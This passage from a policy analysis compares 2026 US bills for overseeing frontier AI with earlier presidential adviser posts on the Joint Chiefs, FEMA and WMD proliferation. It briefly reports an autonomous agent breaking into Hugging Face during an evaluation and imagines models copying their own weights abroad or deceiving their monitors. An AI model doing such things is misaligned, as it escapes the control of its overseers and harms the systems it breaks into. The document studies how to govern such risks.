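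The post also lists the Under Secretary's duties, which do not include advising the President. If a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Under Secretary, may suspend or restrict its training, release or use inside the company. The sponsors are still revising the bill. On 19 November Trahan's office described changes that would let states keep stricter laws, but the revised text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

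### Regulators in other departments

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. That consultation would at least inform people who report to the Director of National Intelligence, who has a legal channel for bringing intelligence to the President.

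However, the bill would miss some of the most important cases. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that this breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so it would probably have fallen outside the bill on both counts.

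MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine a model before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would be compulsory and would cover more risks than the classified cyber benchmark in Trump's June order. But the NSA's findings would still reach the President only if the Secretary of Defense or the DNI passed them on.

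Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in a bill of 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass.

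A Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would head a department, as a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate, and so would have more standing than any under secretary. The secretary could ask to see the President and would normally attend Cabinet meetings. But neither heading a department nor holding Cabinet rank brings a seat on the NSC, so the secretary would join the council only if Congress or the President added the post. Otherwise, the official with the power to approve or block every advanced AI system in the country might be absent when the council discussed one.

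### Barrett's principal adviser

MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Emerging Threats Act would set up an office within the Executive Office of the President, led by a representative appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The representative would sit in the Cabinet, coordinate AI policy across agencies, watch for risks and opportunities, and act as the President's "principal adviser" on threats from AI and other emerging technology. The representative would also have to testify regularly to Congress. Five deputies, also confirmed by the Senate, would cover national security, the economy, relations with companies, other levels of government and foreign countries.

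This is a principal adviser clause for AI threats, the only one among the AI bills described here. MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to advise the NSC, so the bill appears to create only half of the DNI's statutory advisory role. This matters because an official who advises only the President can be left out of the committees where officials settle most questions before the President hears of them.

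Barrett said he had modelled the office on the DNI's. Both have a coordinating role and an adviser clause, but Congress expressly kept the DNI out of the Executive Office, and Barrett would put his representative inside it. In that respect the post looks more like the US Trade Representative, who also works in the Executive Office, has Cabinet rank and is by law the President's principal adviser on trade. Barrett's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the office would join the Cabinet. Congress can grant Cabinet rank by law, but the President decides how often the Cabinet meets and whether its meetings matter.

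The plan's main weakness is its size. It requires six Senate-confirmed officials, and the science office went almost two years without even one confirmed director. The remit is also very broad. It covers jobs, diplomacy, industry relations and technological opportunity, which would give an official many reasons to see the President that have nothing to do with dangerous models. Clayton's work on the Force has the same drawback.

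Barrett's bill will almost certainly expire with this Congress in early January 2027, and he will not be in the next one to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists William Lawrence, a Democrat, as the incoming member for Barrett's seat, Michigan's 7th district. Lawrence also campaigned on the dangers of AI. His plan, as Michigan Public's *Will Lawrence rolls out plan for regulating Big Tech, data centers* (2026) described it, calls for a pause on advanced AI, safety requirements for new models and limits on data centres, but does not mention an adviser to the President.

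Barrett's plan was unusual from the start. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a mid-September round-up of the main bills, covers audits, kill switches, a superintelligence ban and guidelines for AI agents, but no measure that would create an adviser to the President. The new Congress may not be more interested. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Committees that oversee departments have more interest in giving those departments new powers than in creating an official at the White House.

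### How the posts compare

The table sets the existing posts beside the main proposals of 2026.

| Post | Who appoints | Where it sits | Regulates or advises | Duty to advise the President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the science office (1976 law) | President, with Senate consent | Executive Office of the President | Advises | Yes, on all science and technology; the NSC on request |
| Director of the National AI Initiative Office (2020 Act) | Director of the science office | Science office | Neither; coordinates research | None |
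| AI Futures Steering Committee (defence act for 2026) | Leaders serve by virtue of their Pentagon posts | Defense Department | Advises the department | None |
| Director of CAISI (Great American AI Act draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department | Mostly regulates and tests | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act) | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department | Regulates | None among the listed duties |
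| Head of a Department of AI (Sanders and Casar) | President, with Senate consent | Its own department | Regulates | None reported |
| Representative for AI and emerging threats (Barrett) | President, with Senate consent | Executive Office of the President | Advises and coordinates | Yes, as "principal adviser" |

The proposed officials who would learn the most from companies would be the furthest from the President. Barrett's proposed representative would be close to the President, but the reported outline of the bill includes no requirement that companies give the office any information.

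### What is lost when a regulator has no route to the President

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were in force and a developer reported that one of its models had copied its own weights to servers abroad and was still running there. The report would go to the Under Secretary, who would understand it better than almost anyone in government. The Secretary of Commerce could then order the company to stop using the model, but the order would not apply to the foreign servers. Asking another government to seize them, telling military hackers to disable them or warning power companies to prepare would involve other departments, and some of those decisions belong to the President.

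Somebody would therefore have to pass the news from Commerce to the White House. The Secretary of Commerce is not a member of the NSC under either the 1947 Act or Trump's 2025 memorandum. Any reasonable secretary would call the White House in a case this serious, but the President would have no assurance of a warning. The secretary might be travelling, might not understand the technical point, or might have been promoting the same company's exports that week, which is also part of the department's work.

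Less dramatic cases are more likely to be overlooked. Three companies might each report, over a few months, that a model had deceived its monitors. No single report might amount to an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary would have no power to act and perhaps no reason to alert the President. Regulators mostly decide cases and need evidence that meets a legal threshold before they act, but an adviser could say, on suspicion alone, that the pattern was worrying and that the government should prepare.

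The thresholds also limit which models a regulator looks at. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers built an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the regulator would have no authority over it until Congress changed the law. An adviser could still tell the President about it immediately.

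There are good reasons to keep some distance between a regulator and the President. The Under Secretary would license auditors and write rules that companies could challenge in court, and those decisions should rest on evidence and published procedure. An official who saw the President every week could easily come under pressure to be lenient with a favoured company or harsh with an unpopular one. Presidents, however, want advice in private, and they tend to stop inviting people who repeat it to Congress. If Congress gave one person both jobs, that person would owe the President candid advice while having to treat companies impartially.

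That is an argument against merging the jobs, but Congress could still require the regulator to send serious incident reports to the President's adviser without letting the President decide who gets a licence. The law would have to expressly permit the transfer, because companies will hand over trade secrets expecting officials to protect them, and a cautious government lawyer might otherwise hold a report back.

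Commerce's recent experience suggests that this distance is a disadvantage. Trump's June memorandum passed over the department's testing centre, even though its staff had working relations with the main developers. The LessWrong post describes the centre as increasingly sidelined and short of resources, and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Many things could explain this, including rivalry between agencies, but the centre also had no basis in statute and no official legally required to report its findings to the President.

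## The FEMA Administrator and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

Anyone drafting a principal adviser clause for AI can look at how Congress's clauses on other subjects have worked. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress made the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises federal help after disasters, the President's principal adviser on emergencies. The drafters borrowed heavily from the law on the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most fully worked-out clause of this kind. Both laws give the adviser a right to speak but no job protection.

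### The Chairman and the duty to pass on dissent

The Chairman's clause, in section 151 of Title 10 (*Joint Chiefs of Staff*, U.S. Code, 2024), comes from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Until then the heads of the armed services had advised the President as a group, and critics complained that they tended to offer compromises. The Act made one officer, the Chairman, the principal military adviser to the President, the NSC and the Secretary of Defense. Congress added the Homeland Security Council in 2006. The Chairman commands no forces and mostly gives advice.

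A single adviser is easier to hear than a committee, but can also keep the other members' views from the President. Congress addressed this in subsection (d), which lets any of the other seven members of the Joint Chiefs give the Chairman advice that disagrees with the Chairman's own or adds to it. The Chairman must present that advice "at the same time" as the Chairman's own, and so cannot withhold it until the President has decided. The Chairman must also set up procedures to keep a dissent from unduly delaying the main advice.

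This duty is stricter than the Chairman's general duty to describe the range of military opinion, which applies only "as he considers appropriate". Once a colleague formally submits a disagreement, the Chairman no longer has that discretion. The duty does not cover disagreement that a service chief expresses only in private.

A 2016 amendment allowed the other members to advise the President on their own initiative if they first inform the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman. It also repealed their duty to give advice when the President, a council or the Secretary asked for it. Any member may also make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the Secretary, but does not need the Secretary's approval.

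The dissent duty would be well worth copying for AI. Suppose the National Security Agency tested a model and found little to worry about on its cyber benchmark, while the Commerce Department's testing centre found that the model hid its behaviour from monitors. If the adviser sided with the NSA, the centre's director could submit a dissent, and the adviser would have to give the President both views together. Specialists disagree deeply about loss of control, and a president who heard only one of them might not know that others disagreed. The law would have to list who may dissent, as section 151 names the members of the Joint Chiefs.

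None of this protects the Chairman from dismissal. Under the next section of the U.S. Code, the Chairman "serves at the pleasure of the President", and in February 2025 Trump dismissed the Chairman less than a year and a half into a four-year term. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, section 151 now requires the President to notify Congress within five days after removing a member of the Joint Chiefs early, and to explain why. The 2024 edition of the Code has no such rule, so Congress must have added it recently. Because the notice comes after the removal, the rule does not prevent a president from dismissing an officer.

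### The warnings before Hurricane Katrina

FEMA was an independent agency until March 2003, when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast in August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

Part of the failure was that the department's operations centre did not give its leaders an accurate picture of the Gulf Coast, particularly of the failing levees in New Orleans. But the committee also found that officials had plenty of warning. It wrote in *Hurricane Katrina* that top officials at every level of government did not seem to grasp how destructive the storm could be, even though Max Mayfield, the director of the National Hurricane Center, had warned people personally.

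Long before the storm, after the Asian tsunami of 2004, FEMA director Michael Brown told President George W. Bush that the agency did not have the resources for a catastrophe on that scale. He repeatedly gave much the same warning to the White House Chief of Staff, a deputy chief of staff and the budget director, according to *Hurricane Katrina*. At least part of this account comes from Brown himself, who had taken much of the blame for the response and had good reason to show that he had warned people. If the account is right, Brown reached the President without an adviser clause but still did not get the money or staff he wanted, so a legal right of access would not have solved the problem.

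Command also broke down. The federal government had three coordinating bodies with overlapping missions. According to the Associated Press story in Jackson Free Press' *Don't we know it. AP is reporting*, the committee concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had either misunderstood the federal disaster plans or refused to follow them, and that the White House appeared indifferent until two days after the storm hit.

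The committee wanted to abolish FEMA and build a stronger body in its place, still inside the department. Its director would have the same rank as the Deputy Secretary and report directly to the Secretary. *Hurricane Katrina* proposed that the director also advise the President "in a manner akin to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff" and have a direct line to him during catastrophes. The idea for the clause came from this proposal.

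### What Congress copied and what it left out

Congress kept FEMA and its name but accepted many of the other proposed reforms. It put them into the Homeland Security Department's spending act for 2007, which President Bush signed on 4 October 2006, and most of the new FEMA law took effect in March 2007. Section 313 of Title 6 in the U.S. Code makes the FEMA Administrator principal adviser on "all matters relating to emergency management in the United States".

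| Feature | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | FEMA Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the official advises | President, NSC, Homeland Security Council, Secretary of Defense | President, Homeland Security Council, Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Other opinions | Must describe the range of military advice, where the Chairman thinks it appropriate | Must describe the range of options, where the Administrator thinks it appropriate |
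| Colleagues' dissent | Must present any dissent that a member submits | No duty |
| Recommendations to Congress | Allowed after informing the Secretary | Allowed after informing the Secretary |
| Other work | Commands no forces | Runs an agency of about 20,000 people |

The sentence on recommendations to Congress is nearly identical in both laws. The Administrator must also give advice when the President, the council or the Secretary asks for it, a duty much like one the service chiefs had until 2016.

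The NSC is not on the list of those the FEMA Administrator advises by law. This matters little while Trump has the NSC meet as the Homeland Security Council, but a later president could separate the two again, leaving the Administrator with a legal role in advising only the Homeland Security Council. A clause on AI should name both councils, because either could discuss a dangerous model.

Section 313 also lacks the direct line to the President that the Senate committee had proposed. Instead, the President "may" make the Administrator a member of the Cabinet during a disaster, but this does not reduce the Secretary's authority. The Administrator reports directly to the Secretary and is much better placed than the proposed Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have no legal duty to advise the President. Still, an Administrator who disagrees with the Secretary has to bypass an immediate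 superior to advise the President.

Congress also required the Administrator to know emergency management and homeland security, to have shown ability in both, and to have at least five years' experience as a senior manager in any field, public or private. Michael Brown had little background in disasters before he joined FEMA in 2001, and Congress plainly wanted to avoid another appointment like his.

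### Bush's signing statement

Bush objected to parts of the clause on the day he signed it. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (Bush, 2006), he argued that the qualifications excluded "a large portion of those persons best qualified by experience and knowledge" and said the executive branch would interpret them consistently with the President's constitutional power to appoint officials. In response to the provisions on advice, he cited the President's power to supervise the executive branch and told the department and FEMA to get executive branch "review and approval" before sending any recommendations to Congress.

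The complaint about qualifications is hard to believe, because Congress had asked for some knowledge of disasters and five years of management experience, which many candidates would have. Bush may have cared more about the principle than about these requirements. The qualifications stayed in the law, and the Senate could still enforce them by voting against an unqualified nominee.

Bush did more damage to the clause on recommendations to Congress. Congress had required the Administrator to inform the Secretary before making one, but Bush's instruction required the Administrator to get approval. An Administrator who wanted to tell Congress that the department was underfunding FEMA would therefore have needed permission from the administration responsible. Bush did not change anything about advice to the President, which he was already free to reject.

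Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Bush with two Democrats, Joe Lieberman and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana. They were "dismayed" by his stated intention to disregard provisions of the law, according to TerraDaily's *FEMA Signing Statement Blasted*. House members also criticised the statement, according to Government Executive's *Bush, lawmakers at odds over qualifications for FEMA chief* (2006). Congress has amended section 313 only once since then, in 2022, to address the needs of children in disasters, and has not strengthened the clause.

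### Access before and after the clause

In 1996, ten years before Congress wrote the adviser clause, Bill Clinton gave FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, a place in the Cabinet. Brown also reached Bush without the clause. Both men got their access from the presidents they worked for. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the clause helped later administrators, because section 313 doesn't require anyone to record whether the Administrator's advice reached the President or what happened to it. An AI law could easily fix this by requiring the adviser to put serious warnings in writing.

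The events of 2025 and 2026 are a better-documented test. In January 2025 Trump made Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL, temporary head of FEMA, and days later talked about "getting rid" of the agency. Hamilton had criticised FEMA himself and wanted it smaller, but he opposed abolishing it and said so inside the Department of Homeland Security. Officials there accused him and others of leaking details of a private meeting and made him take a polygraph, which he passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump nominates Cameron Hamilton to lead FEMA* (2026).

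On 7 May, Representative Rosa DeLauro asked Hamilton at a House hearing whether FEMA should be abolished. He answered that eliminating it was not "in the best interest of the American people". He added that the decision belonged to the President and Congress, according to Mountain Media News' *Trump nominates ousted FEMA chief to return* (2026). The administration fired him the next day.

The clause gave Hamilton only weak legal support. He was a "senior official performing the duties" of the Administrator, and the Senate had not confirmed him, so a lawyer could argue that a right belonging to "the Administrator" did not extend to him. It is also unclear whether answering a question counts as making a recommendation, or whether he had informed the Secretary, Kristi Noem, beforehand. If he had been a confirmed Administrator and had written to Noem the week before, Section 313 would have made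 his answer proper, but Trump could still have dismissed him, because the section does not mention removal.

The testimony may not have been the only reason Hamilton lost the job. He said later that he knew after the polygraph that he would lose it. Noem also told reporters that same week that Trump thought FEMA should be eliminated, and the administration could say that an agency head should carry out the President's policy. That is reasonable to expect of a manager, but Congress had also given the agency head the job of advising, which is hard to do usefully if the adviser may only agree.

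Hamilton's successor, David Richardson, had no experience managing disasters. In NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026), he said he went to the agency partly to "either shut it down or drastically reduce its size". He planned to cut the headquarters staff from about 6,000 to no more than 2,000 by November 2025. He had earlier led cuts at the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

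Richardson was the sort of appointment that Congress had tried to prevent in 2006, but the qualifications apply only to the Senate-confirmed Administrator, and he was a temporary head. Trump did not need to dispute the qualifications, as Bush had, because he could fill the post with people they did not cover. The law also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to have experience in certain senior posts, but it lets the President waive this requirement in the national interest. Trump did so in 2025 for the successor to the Chairman he had dismissed. A waiver at least makes the President decide openly to do without the experience.

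While Richardson ran FEMA, Noem insisted on personally approving every contract above $100,000. After floods killed people in central Texas in the summer of 2025, tens of thousands of survivors' calls went unanswered because the department had let call centre contracts expire, according to KIOS's *Trump taps former FEMA director to lead the disaster agency again* (2026). A principal adviser with a background in disasters might have warned the President what this rule would do, but Richardson had come to shrink the agency and worked for Noem.

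### A confirmed Administrator again

Trump dismissed Noem in March 2026, and by May he had backed away from abolishing FEMA and nominated Hamilton to lead it. At his June confirmation hearing, no senator questioned Hamilton's suitability, although he had never run a state or local emergency agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick to lead FEMA pledges to be 'fair and reasonable'* (2026). He had worked on emergency response at the State Department and directed emergency medical services at Homeland Security, so he may well have met the legal test, but the senators did little to check. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the committee was considering ten nominees in one day and that the FBI had not finished its background check on Hamilton.

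The Senate confirmed Hamilton on 7 August in a group of 74 nominees, according to The Vindicator's *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA* (2026). By then FEMA had gone more than eighteen months without a confirmed Administrator. Section 313 sets no deadline for filling the post.

The lack of a confirmed Administrator caused practical problems. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, reported that FEMA's staff fell by 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged FEMA to write a new strategic plan, the department replied that the plan would have to wait for a confirmed Administrator. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, said that an acting head is not in a position to start new programmes.

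Hamilton's case is less bleak because he returned. His answer to DeLauro won him respect among emergency managers, including Pete Gaynor, who ran FEMA in Trump's first term. He now has the full legal standing of the post, and *Beyond the Storm*, a House Homeland Security Committee hearing notice, lists him as the only witness at a session on FEMA's readiness on 19 November 2026. But he came back fifteen months later, after Trump had changed his mind and dismissed Noem, and a warning about a dangerous AI model would probably be useless after that long.

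Standing does not guarantee influence either, because the adviser's legal role ends once the President has heard the advice. In July 2026, shortly before Hamilton took over, Trump overrode the agencies involved and denied disaster aid to four states with Democratic governors, although the states met the federal requirements, as Frank also noted.

### Proposals to make FEMA independent

Noem controlled FEMA's budget and contracts, and the officials who turned against Hamilton worked in her department. For these reasons, some members of Congress want to take FEMA out of the department.

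In 2006 the Senate committee considered making FEMA independent again and rejected the idea. It argued that within the department, emergency managers could draw on the Coast Guard, many law enforcement agents and a staff of 180,000, compared with about 2,500 in the old independent agency. It said separation would duplicate facilities, make states deal with two federal bodies, and do nothing about weak leadership or a shortage of money, which it thought were the real problems. The argument was sensible at the time, but in 2025 the department used its control over FEMA to slow the agency down. The committee had hoped to limit that risk by making FEMA a "distinct entity" protected from internal reorganisation.

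The main bill is the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act, from Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat. It would remove FEMA from the Department of Homeland Security (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). Graves and Larsen introduced it in July 2025, and their committee approved it that September (*Chairman Graves Opening Statement from Hearing*). The full House had still not voted on it by 16 July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

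At the July hearing, supporters argued that the bill would make it easier for survivors and local governments to get help (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*). Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a more radical bill next year that would break the whole Department of Homeland Security into standalone bodies with greater independence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*). Democrats will control both chambers then, but Trump could veto her bill.

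Making FEMA independent would mean that its Administrator no longer answered to the Secretary. It would not have saved Hamilton's job, because abolishing FEMA was Trump's own idea, and he could also have dismissed the head of an independent FEMA unless Congress had validly limited his power to do so. Some of the AI bills have the same weakness. Barrett's proposed AI representative would work in the Executive Office of the President with no secretary above, which would avoid the problem Hamilton had with Noem but not the one he had with Trump.

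### How this bears on an AI adviser

If Barrett's representative existed, a senator might ask at a hearing whether an American laboratory should stop training a particular model. The representative might say the model is dangerous, even though the President has said that the country must lead the world in this technology. A principal adviser clause would not prevent the President from dismissing the representative the next morning. Barrett's bill would require regular testimony, so such questions would come up often, and an adviser who remembered what happened to Hamilton might give vague answers.

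The notice rule for the Joint Chiefs is the easiest protection to copy. If the President had to explain a dismissal to Congress within five days, committees would at least know to ask what the adviser had been warning about. Firm limits on dismissal would protect the adviser more but would raise constitutional questions that a notice rule mostly avoids.

Congress could also bar the adviser from running an agency. Hamilton ran FEMA when he spoke against abolishing it, so it was easy to dismiss his view as that of a manager protecting his staff and budget. The Chairman is less open to that suspicion because he commands no forces. An AI adviser who did not run the testing centre could call for its expansion or closure with more credibility. But such an adviser would depend on other people's tests, and so would need a legal right to see the results.

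The law needs a rule for temporary heads of the adviser's office. It could apply the adviser's qualifications and right to speak to anyone performing the adviser's duties, and set a date by which the President must send the Senate a nominee. Without such a rule, a president tired of warnings about AI could replace the adviser with a temporary head who had no background in the subject and wanted to close the office.

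## The coordinator on weapons of mass destruction created in 2007

Ten months after George W. Bush signed the FEMA clause, he signed a law creating another principal adviser, on stopping the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), such as nuclear and biological weapons. The law is the closest precedent in form to Barrett's bill on AI. Bush left the office empty, and Barack Obama gave similar work to a White House aide without seeking Senate confirmation. The office is still in the U.S. Code, but there is no sign that anyone has ever held it.

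### What section 1841 requires

Congress created the office of Coordinator for the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism in section 1841 of the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 August 2007. The section makes the coordinator the President's principal adviser on "all matters" relating to preventing such proliferation and terrorism.

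The President appoints the coordinator and a deputy with the Senate's consent. Both must do the job full time, and neither may hold any other federal post. This rules out holding more than one post at once, as Clayton and Rubio do. It also stops a president from complying by just adding the title to an existing aide's job.

Advice is the first of the coordinator's five duties. The others are to write a national strategy with targets for each agency, lead coordination between agencies, evaluate their programmes and oversee a combined budget. Congress left the budget duty vague. The coordinator should ensure that the budget reflects how serious the problem is, but has no stated power to reject a department's request. The coordinator may hire staff, but may borrow them from a department only if its head agrees, and that section of the law provides no money.

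Congress protected its own access to information more carefully than the coordinator's. The coordinator must send Congress a report on the strategy every year with the President's budget, and congressional committees keep any claim they have to the office's documents and staff. The section gives the coordinator no right to see what the intelligence agencies know.

A companion amendment allowed the coordinator to attend meetings of the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, subject to the President's direction (U.S. Code, *National Security Council*, 2012). The law gave the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the DNI much the same permission for the NSC. But the coordinator's duty was to advise the President, not the councils.

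The section also has the deputy act as coordinator when that post is vacant. This does not help if the President appoints neither of them, and Congress set no deadline for a nomination.

### Seventeen months without a nominee

The Bush administration opposed the post from the start. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007), issued in January while the House was considering the bill, called the coordinator "unnecessary" because the executive branch already had extensive means of coordination, including a 2006 strategy on terrorism. For the same reason, it opposed the bill's temporary commission on WMD.

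The administration also suggested that the Constitution did not allow Congress to direct the President to set up a Senate-confirmed position within the NSC. This objection applies poorly to the final text, which placed the office in the wider Executive Office of the President, where the director of the science office already needed Senate confirmation. Whether Congress can make a president fill such a post is a separate constitutional question.

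Bush did not repeat either objection when he signed the law. In a statement that day, the White House thanked members of Congress for removing provisions that had caused concern, and it did not mention the coordinator. Bush had openly objected to the FEMA clause, and senators had protested at once. This time he made no nomination, so there was no specific event for Congress to protest.

The first annual report was due in early 2008, with the fiscal 2009 budget, but there was no coordinator to write it. In June the Boston Globe reported that the White House did not intend to fill the post any time soon. OODA Loop, a security news site, attributed this to the NSC. Reif (2008), in *Time to Name a Coordinator for WMD Proliferation*, argued that the government badly needed such an official. He blamed a 2005 State Department reorganisation, which merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus,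 for driving out experienced staff.

### The Graham-Talent commission

Congress created the temporary commission despite the White House's opposition. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, reported in December 2008. The report's chapter *Government Organization and Culture* described a government in which many officials worked on the threat and nobody was in charge of it. The deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism told the commission that he spent only about 15 percent of his time exclusively on WMD terrorism. Agencies reported nearly 200 committees and working groups on WMD and terrorism, and one official said that meetings often "crowded out" his own agency's work. The White House had been right that there was already a lot of coordination, but the amount was part of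 the problem.

However, the commission asked Congress to abolish the office, rather than asking the next President to fill it, and to keep the requirement for a senior presidential adviser with the same responsibilities. It worried that Senate confirmation would probably force the coordinator out of the NSC staff, because confirmed officials normally testify to Congress and NSC staff do not. It also feared conflicting guidance within the Executive Office.

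It gave more weight to the adviser's power over other officials. The adviser had to be able to call meetings, give agencies tasks, settle their disputes and adjust programme budgets through a direct link to the White House budget office. Departments also had to see the adviser as the President's "alter ego" on the subject. Congress could put most of those powers into law, but the president has to choose to treat the adviser as an alter ego.

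The commission also played a small part in prolonging the vacancy. In September 2008 the administration briefed it on a new proposal for the post. Because the election was near, the commission advised the White House to discuss the plan with the incoming administration before deciding.

### Obama's coordinator

Obama was interested in the subject before section 1841 applied to him. As a senator running for president, he co-sponsored a measure that became law and required the White House to produce a plan for reducing nuclear threats, according to *Congress May Track Threat Reduction More Closely*. In November 2008 Matthew Bunn of Harvard urged him in a report to put a senior White House official in charge of countering nuclear terrorism, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *Obama should appoint nuclear terrorism czar, says new report*. On 8 December, days after the commission issued its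 report, the Boston Globe reported that his advisers said he would appoint an official to coordinate work against nuclear and biological terrorism.

Less than a week after taking office, Obama had reportedly chosen Gary Samore, a vice president of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank and a former senior director on the NSC staff. The Arms Control Association (2009) gave his title as White House Coordinator for Arms Control and WMD Terrorism. He took the job without a Senate vote, so he could not have held the office in section 1841. The Ploughshares Fund's *President names WMD czar* was therefore not quite right to describe his appointment as filling the post that Congress had mandated.

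His duties were still very close to the ones in the law. The Counter Extremism Project's short biography *Gary Samore* describes him as the President's principal adviser on all matters relating to arms control and the prevention of WMD proliferation and terrorism. Apart from arms control, that is almost word for word the first duty in section 1841. He also coordinated the agencies' programmes, as the law requires of the coordinator. A later biography is weaker evidence of his duties than an official job description from 2009 would be, but this one was evidently written with the statute in mind.

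Obama's version of the position left out the law's requirements for Senate confirmation and annual reports to Congress. Samore's job also covered arms control, a large addition in 2009, when the main nuclear treaty with Russia was about to expire.

Some specialists worried about this breadth before Samore started work. In The New Republic's *Waiting For The Nukes Team*, one predicted that Iran and North Korea would take up all the attention, because events kept pushing them forward, while badly guarded nuclear material would continue to get little. But Samore went on to lead American preparations for the international summits on nuclear security in 2010 and 2012. The New Republic also reported that Laura Holgate worked under him on WMD terrorism and threat reduction. The worry fits biological weapons better. The Graham-Talent commission wrote in January 2010 that the administration understood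 the nuclear threat well but had shown no equal urgency about a large biological attack. Other officials shared responsibility for that, but section 1841 covers both nuclear and biological weapons.

The commission was not satisfied with the appointment either. Its *The Clock Is Ticking* (October 2009) called for a senior official with direct access to the President and stated that "no such person has been designated", though Obama had chosen Samore nine months earlier. Its report card (2010), published three months later, acknowledged that Obama had appointed a WMD coordinator but still found no official with both enough authority over the agencies and direct access to the President. The commission had wanted an alter ego and may have set a very high standard. Even so, its complaint was that Samore, whose biography calls him the President's principal adviser, lacked the standing such an adviser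 needs.

### After Samore

Samore left in early 2013, after four years, for Harvard's Belfer Center (2013). In March Obama gave his work to Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, until then the NSC's top adviser on Europe. According to Collina's *White House Fills Expanded WMD Post*, her new post added defence policy to Samore's portfolio, and White House officials said this would improve coordination. Congress had wanted one person to work full time on preventing WMD proliferation and terrorism, but by 2013 the official responsible for that also handled arms control and defence policy.

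In December 2016 Congress rewrote the section on the NSC. The new text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018), no longer names the WMD coordinator among the officials who may attend meetings. The change had little practical effect because the President can still invite any officer, but it suggests that by then few people in Congress expected a coordinator to attend.

Section 1841 is still in force, codified in the U.S. Code as *Office of the United States Coordinator*, and Congress has not amended it since 2007. There is no sign that Trump or Joe Biden nominated anyone to the office. Parts of the text are outdated. The coordinator must still consult regularly with the Graham-Talent commission, a temporary body that Congress extended by one year in 2009, and must plan how to preserve American investment in nuclear security in Russia. A law on AI with that much detail would probably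 become outdated faster.

### Whether the law made a difference

One reading of this history is that a post the President does not want stays empty, even if Congress creates it by law. Bush nominated nobody in his more than seventeen months under the law, while Obama reportedly chose Samore less than a week after taking office. The law was the same for both, so the difference lay in what each president wanted. Even Obama, who wanted an adviser on this subject, preferred one whom the Senate had not confirmed.

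Alternatively, the law may have put pressure on the White House to name someone. Critics in 2008 could point out that Bush had not filled a post Congress had created, which was more awkward for him than a general complaint about poor coordination. The administration brought its own proposal to the commission about three months after the Globe's story. The same act had created the commission, whose report came days before the news of Obama's plan. The commission may have done more to get a coordinator appointed than the section of the act that created the post.

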